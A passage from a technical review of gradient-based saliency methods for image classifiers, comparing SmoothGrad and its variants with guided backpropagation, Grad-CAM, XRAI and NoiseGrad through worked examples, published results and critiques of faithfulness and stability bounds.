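The name SmoothGrad also covers some methods that transform the gradients before averaging them. Sarpong and Commey define it as the average of the absolute values, E|g(x + ε)|. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this variant doesn't appear in the original paper, although it was the default in the open-source code. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* uses the name SmoothGrad-Squared for the square of the average instead. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives a formula for it.

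In the running example, at the origin with σ = 0.1, these choices give very different maps.

| Combination of the gradients | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.27 |
| Average of absolute values | 1 | 1.27 |
| Average of squares | 1 | 2.00 |
| Square of the average | 1 | 0.07 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 0 | 1.93 |

The plain average and its square rank x₁ first, and the other three rank x₂ first. The derivative for x₂ swings between −2 and 2, so its positive and negative values mostly cancel in a plain average. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging prevents this by removing the signs. Taking the absolute value after averaging, for display, does less harm because it only hides the direction of the effect.

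The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, here 0.07 + 1.93. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore combines the size of the blurred gradient with how much the gradient varies across the noisy copies, while VarGrad measures only the variation. Adding 5x₁ to the function would raise the slope for x₁ from 1 to 6 and leave its VarGrad score at 0. Seo and colleagues call VarGrad independent of the gradient, and their analysis is correct on this point. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.9), VarGrad gives both variables 0.18, since each is the larger one in some of the copies.

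These variants are no longer gradients of the blurred model. Sarpong and Commey note this for absolute values, since the average of absolute values generally differs from the absolute value of the average. A small example shows that the problem goes further. The gradient of f = x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), and averaging its squares over the noise gives

(x₂² + σ², x₁² + σ²).

If x₂² + σ² and x₁² + σ² were a function's derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂, differentiating the first by x₂ would give the same result as differentiating the second by x₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The results are 2x₂ and 2x₁, so no such function exists. The same check rules out averages of absolute values. A linear model is enough to show that VarGrad isn't the gradient of the blurred model. Blurring leaves a linear model unchanged, so its gradient is still its list of weights, but the variance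 is 0 for every feature.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scores are no longer slopes, so multiplying them by a small step doesn't predict the change in the blurred score, whereas multiplying the plain average by the step does. They also exaggerate differences between pixels, since doubling every gradient at a pixel quadruples its score. They can still rank pixels usefully. Hooker and colleagues found that both did far better than the plain average in a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the network.

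### Faults that averaging keeps

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging as an addition to any gradient-based method and reported that it made the maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation more coherent. The general formula replaces g with the chosen method's map. Kindermans and colleagues point out that averaging does not change the underlying method, which is why SmoothGrad always had the same result in their input-shift test as the method it averaged.

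Averaging cancels only errors that vary from copy to copy. For f(x) = 3x, gradient times input gives a pixel coded as 0 a score of 0, even though the output depends on that pixel. Adding zero-mean noise ε to the pixel changes the score to 3ε, which averages to 0 over the copies, so using more copies doesn't correct the error.

Averaging may also fail to correct saturation. The raw gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 is 0. If the inputs range from 0 to 2, the highest recommended noise level is σ = 0.4. Only 0.6% of copies then fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives x a score of 0.006. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1. Averaging also doesn't fix the raw gradient's failure at the peak of the sine wave, because the blurred wave peaks in the same place and its slope there is still 0.

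When SmoothGrad averages integrated gradients, it keeps a modified form of completeness. The scores for each noisy copy add up to f(x + ε) − f(x′), so with a fixed baseline x′ the averaged scores add up to f_σ(x) − f(x′), where f_σ(x) is the blurred score at the image. This total can differ from f(x) − f(x′), the change the user wanted to explain.

### Copies outside the training data

The average also depends on how the network behaves on images unlike any it was trained on, because the noise can push pixel values outside the possible range, making a black pixel darker than black. Zhou and colleagues measured this by making 50 copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise. Every photograph had some out-of-range values, as expected with so many random values per image, and 12.62% of all pixel values were out of range.

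Noise pushes dark and bright pixels out of the valid range most often. At 20% noise, a pixel in the middle of the range falls outside it in about 1% of copies, while a black or white pixel does so in half of them. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, 16% of all noisy pixel values would fall outside it, and halving the noise would halve that share.

Zhou and colleagues blame these values for the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps. Their method, AdaptGrad, adds less noise to a pixel the closer its value is to either end of the range, and none at the very end. It produced sparser maps than SmoothGrad with every network and underlying method they tested. This doesn't establish that those values cause the remaining noise, though, because AdaptGrad also changes how much each pixel is blurred.

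Even if every value stayed in range, the copies would not resemble photographs, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values and independent noise destroys this similarity. The copies are also not especially close to the original. Adding independent noise to d values moves an image by about σ√d, and when d is large, almost every copy lies at nearly this distance. With 10% noise, this is a tenth of the distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one. The blurred-model identity still holds for such copies, but a network trained only on clean photographs was not trained to have sensible gradients at these points.

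## Whether averaging must cost faithfulness

A SmoothGrad map exactly describes the blurred model, so using it to explain the original model substitutes one model for another. Ye and Farnia argue that this substitution reduces faithfulness and that more noise reduces it further. Mehrpanah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Yeh and colleagues argue that moderate averaging can make a map both steadier and more faithful. Most of the dispute arises because the first two groups compare the averaged map with the raw gradient, while Yeh's group compares it with how the model's output responds to larger changes in the input.

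### Distance from the raw gradient

Ye and Farnia start from training stability, meaning how little a map changes when someone retrains the model on other data from the same source. They treat it as separate from stability under small changes to the input. Write Φ_S(x) for the map of a network trained on the data set S, and Φ̄(x) for the average map over all the networks that the same procedure could produce from data sets of that size. The loss of one network's map is its distance from this average:

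ℓ(S, x) = ‖Φ_S(x) − Φ̄(x)‖.

The stability error is the largest expected change in this loss when S′ differs from S in a single training example:

max over S, S′, x of E[ℓ(S, x) − ℓ(S′, x)].

The expectation covers the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples. Their fidelity error measures how far averaging over noise ε moves the map:

max over S, x of E‖E_ε[Φ_S(x + ε)] − Φ_S(x)‖.

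An unsmoothed map has a fidelity error of 0 by definition.

The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂), illustrates both quantities. Suppose retraining flips the sign of the sine term, giving x₁ − 0.1 sin(20x₂). The two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.2, but their raw gradients at the origin are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The table shows how averaging affects the maps.

| σ | Distance from the raw gradient | Distance between the two models' maps |
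|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 2.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.001 |

The two models have the same weight of 1 on x₁ but differ in the ripple. Averaging keeps the weight and removes the ripple, so as the models' saliency maps become more alike, each map moves further from its own model's gradient.

### What the bounds prove

For the raw gradient, Ye and Farnia prove an upper bound on the stability error that shrinks as the training set grows. For SmoothGrad, the same bound gains a factor proportional to

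(1/σ)^(1/(βc + 1)),

where β limits how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change and c sets the size of the training steps. The exponent is less than 1, so doubling the noise less than halves the bound. With βc = 1, for example, doubling the noise lowers it by 29%. At very small noise levels the whole factor exceeds 1, and the theorem then promises no improvement.

Their upper bound on the fidelity error is Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices. The bound grows with σ, but the error itself may not. For a linear model, the error is 0 at every noise level, because blurring leaves a linear function unchanged. The stability bounds are also upper bounds, so the true errors could lie anywhere below them.

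A bound proportional to σ can also fail for a single trained ReLU network. Just to the right of 0, ReLU(x) has a slope of 1, but about half of the noisy copies of the input land on the flat side, so SmoothGrad gives about ½. However small σ is, some input is close enough to the kink for this to happen, so the largest error stays near ½ while the bound goes to 0. The ResNets in the experiments use ReLUs, so the claim that fidelity falls as σ rises depends on the measurements.

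### Networks trained on different photographs

Because retraining a network for every possible one-example change would take far too long, Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on disjoint sets of images and measured the average distance between their maps. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this distance fell steadily as σ rose, while each smoothed map moved steadily farther from its unsmoothed version. Ten networks, each trained on a separate part of ImageNet, showed the same pattern for noise levels up to 30% of the pixel range.

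However, plain distances can exaggerate the gain. Averaging shrinks many scores because positive and negative derivatives cancel, and two maps with smaller scores are closer together even if they disagree just as much in proportion. So the researchers also measured resemblance in two ways. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures, and equals 1 if they are identical. The other measure takes the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map and divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one.

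The table shows selected results before and after averaging, with 15% noise, 100 copies and 512 test photographs. Grad-CAM computes a coarse, blocky map from a late layer of the network. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are newer architectures than the ResNets.

| Networks compared | Method | SSIM | Overlap of top 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different photographs | Raw gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
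| Two ResNet50s, different photographs | Integrated gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Two ResNet50s, different photographs | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | Raw gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | Raw gradient | 0.102 → 0.167 | 0.035 → 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Raw gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
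| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

The overlap rose in all 18 of Ye and Farnia's comparisons, and SSIM rose in 15. In the other three, shown in the table, SSIM fell for Grad-CAM and for integrated gradients on the last pair, and did not change for the raw gradient on that pair. Ye and Farnia attribute the Grad-CAM result to cases where smoothing greatly altered one network's map but not the other's.

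The overlap is still low after doubling from 0.061 to 0.122, which corresponds to an increase from about 57 shared pixels out of 500 to about 109. Two random sets of 500 pixels from a 224-by-224 photograph would share about five, so the maps clearly have something in common. But if a researcher published the 500 brightest pixels of one SmoothGrad map as a finding about the data, nearly four fifths of them would not be among the brightest 500 for a second network trained on different photographs.

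Agreement between networks also doesn't prove that either map is right, since a constant map would be the same after any retraining. The fidelity error has the opposite bias, because it penalizes every departure from the raw gradient, including the removal of a fluctuation that only one training run produced.

### Measuring the cost in frequencies

The explanation gap that Mehrpanah and colleagues define also takes the raw gradient as its standard. If f̃ is the surrogate whose gradient a method reports in place of the model's own, the gap is

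G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

taken over the training data. For SmoothGrad the surrogate is the blurred model, so this is the squared distance between the two maps, totalled over many inputs instead of taken at the worst one.

Many other methods have no surrogate that anyone has written down, so the researchers estimate the gap from the maps' spatial frequencies. Any map is a sum of waves, some of which vary slowly across the picture and some of which change from one pixel to the next. The power spectrum S(ω) gives the strength of the waves at each frequency ω. After scaling S to sum to 1, they define the expected frequency as

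EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω.

Grainy maps have a higher expected frequency than smooth ones. Their proxy for the explanation gap is the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the raw gradient and the other map. They averaged the results over 1,000 images and multiplied them by 10,000. The first two networks in the table are small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

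| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with ReLUs | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Small network trained with smooth activations | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Averaging lowered the expected frequency by 27% in the small ReLU network, by 6% in ResNet50 and by less than 1% in the transformer. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained a version of the transformer with ReLUs, and SmoothGrad left its expected frequency unchanged to three decimal places, so the original transformer's smoother activation function doesn't explain the small drop. The effect of averaging on graininess depends heavily on the architecture, so a result from a plain ReLU network may not hold for a transformer.

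Two different maps can still have a gap near zero, because a power spectrum records how strong each wave is but not where its peaks fall. For example, a map with one bright pixel on the left has the same spectrum as a map with one bright pixel on the right, so the gap between them is 0. The researchers also replaced the scores with their ranks before computing the spectrum, which discards the sizes of the scores. The transformer result therefore shows only that the two maps are about equally grainy. SmoothGrad doesn't need the proxy, because both gradients are available and the distance between them is easy to compute.

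The proxy works better for ranking methods on one network, and Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend using it this way. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM had the largest gap, 0.130. The paper gives Grad-CAM's expected frequency as 1.133. This cannot be right, given that gap and the raw gradient's expected frequency of 0.263, and is probably a misprint for 0.133.

### A theorem that smoothing can help

Yeh and colleagues judge maps by max-sensitivity and infidelity, the mean squared error when the map predicts how the output changes under chosen perturbations. Their first theorem concerns max-sensitivity. If Φ_k(x) is the average of the maps Φ(z) at inputs z near x, then

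SENS_MAX(Φ_k, x) ≤ average over z of SENS_MAX(Φ, z).

This is because the distance between two averages cannot exceed the average distance between their members. But the theorem's upper bound is an average over neighbours, so it does not guarantee lower sensitivity at every input. For example, the raw gradient of ReLU(x) is 0 at x = −0.15 and at every input within 0.1 of it, so its max-sensitivity there is 0. With σ = 0.1, the SmoothGrad score rises from 0.07 at that point to 0.31 at −0.05, so its max-sensitivity is 0.24.

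The second theorem bounds infidelity:

INFD(Φ_k, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) · average over z of INFD(Φ, z).

C₁ is the difference between the model's responses at x and at its neighbours, divided by the error from using the neighbours' maps to predict the response at x. It is small when the map changes much faster than the model's behaviour. C₂ is the square of the neighbours' average error divided by their average squared error. It is at most 1, and it is small when some neighbours' maps overestimate the change and others underestimate it, so that the errors cancel. Averaging is therefore most likely to help when the map is erratic but the model responds in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood.

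The paper's stated condition is C₁ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the denominator is positive only if C₁ is below ¼. In the running example, where the noise and the Gaussian perturbations both have standard deviation 0.1, C₁ is about 0.55. This value meets the stated condition but makes the bound on the squared error negative, which is impossible because a squared error can't be below zero. With the condition corrected to C₁ < ¼, the theorem doesn't cover the running example.

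Yeh and colleagues add that the average infidelity of the neighbours is usually very close to the infidelity at x itself, so the bound also serves as a comparison with the original map. But in the running example, the two differ by a factor of more than 20. For perturbations of standard deviation 0.01, the raw gradient at the origin has an infidelity of 0.00000026, while the average over neighbours at σ = 0.1 is about 0.0000059. An averaged map could therefore have a lower infidelity than the neighbourhood average but a higher one than the gradient it replaced.

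### Measured infidelity before and after averaging

Experiments by Yeh and colleagues support the theorem's conclusion. The table gives infidelity before and after averaging, and lower values are better. In the first column, the maps are slopes and each perturbation replaces the image with a noisy baseline. In the other columns, each map is multiplied by the difference between image and baseline, and the perturbations remove square patches.

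| Method averaged | MNIST, slopes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 4.12 → 1.84 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.75 → 1.52 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 → 1.84 | 2.38 → 1.88 | 15.99 → 13.93 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

Averaging lowered infidelity in eleven of the twelve cases and left it unchanged in the other. It also lowered max-sensitivity in eleven, all but the raw gradient on CIFAR-10. The paper's claim that averaging improved both measures for every method and data set is therefore slightly too strong, but averaging never made either measure worse. The gains on ImageNet are tiny, and each figure is a mean over only 50 images.

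All these perturbations are large. One kind replaces the whole image, and the other removes patches of up to 30 by 30 pixels on ImageNet. They test the raw gradient on changes far bigger than those it describes, so they don't show whether averaging would help with very small ones. The researchers also rescaled each map to fit the output changes as well as possible before scoring it, so the scores reflect the map's direction, not its overall size.

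Lower infidelity did not make the maps much more useful to people. In the study with photographs of birds and frogs, averaging reduced the raw gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants still did no better than chance.

Subhash and colleagues cite several other papers to support the view that averaging can make a map both more stable and more faithful. But they consider the trade-off unavoidable when the model's own behaviour changes quickly. They report a proof by Tan and Tian (2023) that robust models produce more robust explanations than non-robust ones, which suggests that some of the instability comes from the model rather than the saliency method. Averaging can improve both properties only where the map is less stable than the behaviour it is supposed to describe, which depends on the size of the input changes.

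### Matching the noise to the change

As in the running example, the map with the least infidelity under Gaussian perturbations is generally a SmoothGrad map. Let each perturbation I change every feature independently, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The general formula for the map with the least infidelity is

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))].

It simplifies in four steps:

1. Because the features change independently, E[I Iᵀ] is s² times the identity matrix, so the inverse just divides by s².
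2. The term E[I · f(x)] is 0, because f(x) is a fixed number and I averages to 0. This leaves −E[I · f(x − I)] / s².
3. The noise ε = −I has the same distribution as I. Substituting it gives E[ε · f(x + ε)] / s².
4. By Stein's lemma, this equals E[∇f(x + ε)], which is SmoothGrad with σ = s.

As in any least-squares problem, the infidelity of another map Φ exceeds the minimum by an amount that depends on its distance from the best one:

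INFD(Φ) = INFD(Φ*) + s² · ‖Φ − Φ*‖².

For the raw gradient, this extra error is s² times the squared distance between the raw gradient and the SmoothGrad map. The fidelity error of Ye and Farnia and the explanation gap of Mehrpanah and colleagues are based on the same distance. This distance is an error in SmoothGrad if the map is supposed to match the gradient at the point, but an error in the raw gradient if the map is supposed to predict the output under changes of size s = σ. When s = σ, averaging never raises infidelity and lowers it whenever the two maps differ, with no condition on C₁.

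The table gives the infidelity of four maps at the origin of the running example for three sizes of perturbation.

| Map | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.00000026 | 0.0022 | 0.034 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.01 | 0.00000010 | 0.0020 | 0.033 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.05 | 0.000056 | 0.00064 | 0.013 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.00029 | 0.0029 | 0.0043 |

In every column, the best map is the one whose noise matches the perturbations. At s = 0.1, the raw gradient has eight times the infidelity of the SmoothGrad map with σ = 0.1. At s = 0.01, that SmoothGrad map has about 1,100 times the infidelity of the raw gradient. The two have equal infidelity at s = 0.053.

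The noise level need not match the size of the changes exactly. For changes of size 0.05, SmoothGrad beats the raw gradient at any noise level below about 0.088. For changes of size 0.01, the noise level must be below about 0.014. Above this limit, which is lower for smaller changes, averaging makes the map worse than the raw gradient.

Yeh and colleagues invented a function that behaves similarly. Its gradient is (1, 0) in some strips of the plane and (0, 1) in the strips between them. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second variable has no effect, but raising that variable to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large area gives about (½, ½), which correctly predicts this rise of 2. They use this example to explain why SmoothGrad can be more faithful. But raising the second variable from 11.9 by only 0.05 leaves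 the output at 16, as the raw gradient predicts, while the averaged map predicts a rise of 0.025.

Even when SmoothGrad is the best linear summary of a response, its infidelity can be high. At s = 0.1, a map that gives x₂ no weight has an infidelity of 0.0050, and the best weight, 0.27, only lowers this to 0.0043. The sine wave rises and falls too many times over that distance for a single slope to describe it well.

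The exact match also depends on Gaussian perturbations. If the perturbations are spread evenly over an interval, the best map gives more weight to gradients near the input than to those near the ends, so an average with evenly spread noise is not optimal. For other kinds of change, SmoothGrad can be far from the best map. In the MNIST test with noisy baselines, it scored 1.84, while the map that Yeh and colleagues designed for those perturbations scored 0.51. SmoothGrad best describes what happens when every pixel changes independently by a random amount, which few people looking at a photograph want to know.

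### Choosing the noise level

Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ according to the map's purpose. Explaining why a particular network misclassified a photograph requires a map close to that network's own gradient, including any quirks of its training. When researchers use a network to learn about the world, they need a map that would look similar after retraining. Ye and Farnia's examples include a study that used saliency maps to find the region of retinal photographs related to anaemia, where a pattern peculiar to one training run would be a false discovery.

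The two versions of the running example show why the purposes differ. An engineer whose model changed its decision after x₂ moved by 0.01 needs to see x₂'s weight of 2, which SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 reduces to 0.27. A researcher who wants to know which variable matters in the data has little use for that weight, because its sign is reversed in the retrained model. The smoothed maps give the researcher the right answer by ranking x₁ first in both models.

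In debugging, it is safer to choose the noise level by the size of the change in question than to assume that little or no noise is best. For very small changes the raw gradient is enough, and for independent random changes of size s, the noise level should be close to s. But an engineer may suspect that the network relied on a fence behind the animal. Removing the fence would be a large change that the raw gradient may predict badly, and no noise level corresponds to it, so the engineer should cover the fence and run the network again.

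For discovery, training stability alone cannot determine the noise level. If a model's output is bounded, increasing the noise eventually drives every SmoothGrad score towards 0, and maps that are nearly 0 everywhere are close together. Measures that don't depend on the size of the scores are a better guide. Ye and Farnia found that the largest gains in SSIM and in the overlap of the top pixels required a suitable σ. A reasonable choice is the smallest noise level beyond which the overlap between retrained networks' maps stops improving, checked on networks not used to choose it. Even then, all the networks may have learned the same spurious pattern, such as a hospital's label in the corner of its scans, and agreement between their maps would not reveal it.

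### Reporting a sweep

The best noise level depends on the purpose, so readers can't properly judge a map shown at only one σ. A sweep shows results at several noise levels, starting with the raw gradient (σ = 0). For each level, it should give the infidelity for at least two stated perturbation sizes s, the agreement between maps from separately trained networks, and the distance from the raw gradient. Both σ and s should be in the same units, usually a fraction of the pixel range. Anyone who rescales the maps before measuring infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues did, should say so, because a map can then score well even if all its slopes are far too large.

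The number of copies also affects the result. With n copies, random sampling adds on average

(s²/n) · Σᵢ vᵢ

to the infidelity, where vᵢ is the variance of the derivative for feature i across the noisy copies. In the running example with σ = s = 0.1, using 50 copies raises the infidelity from 0.0043 to about 0.0047. In a colour photograph the sum runs over 150,528 values, so the addition can be much larger, although the error for any one pixel is no greater. If infidelity rises with σ in a sweep, the cause may be this sampling error and not the blur. Repeating part of the sweep with twice as many copies separates the two, because doubling n halves the sampling error and leaves the effect of the blur unchanged.

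Anyone who uses a sweep to pick a noise level should report the final results on different images, since the level that happens to do best on one sample tends to do less well on another. The sweep also shows which conclusions depend on σ. In the running example, the ranking of the two variables at the origin reverses as σ grows, so a claim about which matters more is incomplete without the noise level.

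## Other ways to get a quieter map

SmoothGrad quiets a map by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. Other methods reduce the specks by changing how derivatives pass back through the network, taking a different path from the baseline, scoring whole regions, adding noise to the weights, or setting small scores to zero. All of these methods replace the model's own gradient at the image with something else. Retraining the network can make the raw gradient itself quieter, but the retrained network may also make different decisions.

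### Guided backpropagation

Software computes a gradient by passing derivatives back from the class score to the pixels, one layer at a time. Let y be a ReLU's input for the given image, and let R be the derivative of the score with respect to the ReLU's output. The ReLU passes back either R or 0, and the methods differ in the condition for passing R:

- Raw gradient: y is positive.
- Deconvolutional network: R is positive.
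- Guided backpropagation: both are positive.

The condition on R removes signals that count against the class. For S = 2·ReLU(x₁) − 3·ReLU(x₂) at (1, 1), the raw gradient is (2, −3), but guided backpropagation gives (2, 0), so x₂, the variable with the larger effect, disappears from the map.

A recent review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), counts the relatively high resolution of guided backpropagation maps among their main strengths. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that much of this sharpness comes from the photograph. They analysed a network with random weights, in which a layer of small filters scans the image and a final layer combines the results into class scores. Let wᵢ be a filter and vᵢ its weight in the class score. For one patch q of the image, the two maps add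 up the following terms over the filters that are on:

- Raw gradient: Σᵢ vᵢ · wᵢ
- Guided backpropagation: Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ

A filter is active only if wᵢ·q is positive, so the active filters point, on average, in the direction of the patch. In the raw gradient, positive and negative values of vᵢ cancel this shared direction and leave random noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative values, so the shared direction remains and the sum resembles the patch. Together, the patches approximately reproduce the image. The choice of class affects only the vᵢ, and with enough filters the average of max(vᵢ, 0) is about the same for every class, so the map is too. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

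The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't apply directly to trained networks, for which Nie and colleagues rely on experiments. When they tested VGG-16, a widely used image network, on a photograph of a tabby cat, the raw gradient changed greatly from one class to another, while the guided backpropagation map barely changed. The guided backpropagation map therefore does little to explain why the network chose "tabby" over some other class.

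The map can still contain useful information. When Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation had lower infidelity than the raw gradient, possibly because removing an object or a strong edge usually changes the output, and a partial copy of the image shows where these are. Guided backpropagation also does not always make the map less grainy. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it lowered the expected frequency, their measure of graininess, from 0.390 to 0.300 in a small ReLU network but raised it from 0.263 to 0.294 in ResNet50.

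### A different path for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves every pixel from the baseline to the image at the same rate. On the way, the path can pass through images where the network has large derivatives that have little to do with the photograph, and the map adds them all up. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses the path as it goes:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current point.
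2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick those with the smallest derivatives in absolute size.
3. Move only those pixels towards the image, and add their contributions to the map.
4. Repeat until every pixel matches the image.

Completeness still holds, but the method can hide features that matter. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The gradient is (2 + x₂, x₁), and integrated gradients gives (2.5, 0.5). The guided path starts with x₂, whose derivative is 0 while x₁ is 0, and moves it to 1 without changing the output. It then moves x₁ to 1, which raises the output by 3. The resulting map is (3, 0), which gives x₂ no weight even though changing the input to (1, 0) would lower the output from 3 to 2.

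The path makes no difference when the features don't interact. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂), each variable's contribution doesn't depend on the other's value, so the guided method returns the same map as integrated gradients. The guided method can only remove noise that comes from interactions between pixels.

The guided path is also longer than the straight one, by a factor of up to √N for N features. It reaches this maximum in the two-variable example, where its length is 2 instead of √2. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it could be up to 388 times as long. The number of gradients grows at the same rate as for integrated gradients, but the steps for one image can't be calculated in parallel because each depends on the previous one.

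### Scoring regions

Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level noise by not computing scores for pixels. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes, it uses the gradients that flow into the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel is a small grid recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Write Aₖ(p) for the value of channel k at position p. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight and combines the channels:

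cₖ = average over p of ∂S/∂Aₖ(p),

map(p) = max(0, Σₖ cₖ · Aₖ(p)).

In ResNet50 the grid has 7 × 7 positions for a 224-by-224 photograph, so the map has only 49 numbers. Software enlarges it to cover the image, and each number stands for a block of about 32 by 32 pixels. This makes the map smooth by construction. Its overall structure differed little between the two ResNet50s that Ye and Farnia trained on different photographs.

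The map loses detail, since 49 numbers can't show whether the network relies on a gazelle's eye or on the whole head. Averaging the derivatives over positions can also introduce errors. Suppose a layer has one channel with two positions, whose values are 1 and 3, and the score is twice the first value. The derivatives are 2 and 0, so the channel's weight is 1 and the map is (1, 3). The map gives the second position three times the value of the first, even though the second has no effect on the score. This error can't arise at the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, because the network averages each channel over all positions before computing the scores, which makes the derivative the same at every position in a channel.

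*Grad-CAM* recovers detail by multiplying the coarse map by a fine-grained one, usually from guided backpropagation, to produce Guided Grad-CAM. A short companion paper, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), reports that these combined maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions. But if guided backpropagation hardly changes with the class, any difference between the combined maps for two classes comes almost entirely from the coarse map, and the fine lines mostly show what the highlighted area looks like.

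*XRAI* (2019) instead starts from the integrated gradients score of each pixel. It divides the photograph into regions of similar appearance, adds up the scores in each, and ranks the regions. Grad-CAM tends to highlight one spot on a dog's face, such as an eye, and spread outwards from it, while XRAI can pick out both eyes and the snout separately.

Adding up scores within a region removes much of the noise because positive and negative specks cancel, but it also hides how the scores are distributed. In a region of 400 pixels, one pixel with a score of 40 and the rest at zero gives the same total as 400 pixels with a score of 0.1 each, so a network that depends on a single pixel looks like one that uses the whole region. The region borders come from the photograph, so they carry no information about the network.

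*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain predictions about whether people would see part of a phone screen as tappable. It warns that region summaries may leave out important details. People also needed practice to read the maps. For example, the map for a button can highlight the text next to it, because the network would no longer classify the button as tappable without that text. A reader could easily conclude that the text itself is tappable.

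### Noise on the weights

SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and perturbs the image. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, do the reverse. They make copies of the network, multiply every weight in each copy by a random number with mean 1, compute each copy's gradient at the original image, and average the results. If w is the full list of weights and ηₖ holds the random multipliers for copy k, the map is

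M(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x; w · ηₖ).

They expect this to work because moving the network's decision boundary is much like moving the image relative to it. For example, a unit in the first layer has input Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Adding noise εᵢ to the pixels changes this input by Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ, while multiplying the weights by ηᵢ changes it by Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(ηᵢ − 1). Both add a random amount to the unit's input. But the effect of noise in a weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so at this layer it is zero for a pixel coded as 0.

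Suppose someone multiplies each coefficient in the running example by an independent random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. At the origin, the derivative with respect to x₂ is the product of the two coefficients in the sine term, which averages to 2, so the map stays at (1, 2). SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 would give (1, 0.27) there. But at x₂ = 0.5, the same weight noise shrinks the score for x₂ from −1.68 to −0.17. The amount of smoothing with weight noise thus depends on where the input lies, which is hard to justify when the zero point of the pixel scale is arbitrary.

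Bykov and colleagues report that NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, which combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad, significantly outperformed the baseline methods on several criteria. The resulting map is an average over many slightly different networks, none of which made the prediction. It may suit a researcher looking for patterns that don't depend on exact weights, but it is less suited to explaining why one network made a mistake, since the mistake may depend on weights that the noise changes.

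### Keeping only the top pixels

Zhou and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made maps less sparse in most of their comparisons. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), Levine and colleagues introduced a sparsified version that selects pixels in each noisy copy before averaging. In its simplest form, a pixel gets 1 if its derivative is among the largest in that copy and 0 otherwise. Its final score is the share of copies in which it got 1.

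The aim was mainly to protect the map against adversarial images. Ordinary derivatives have no upper limit, so a few copies with huge values could move a SmoothGrad map a long way. A score that is always 0 or 1 can't do this, and a guarantee follows. Let P(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If a pixel makes the list in a share p of all possible noisy copies, then after any change of length r to the image, its share lies between

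P(P⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and P(P⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

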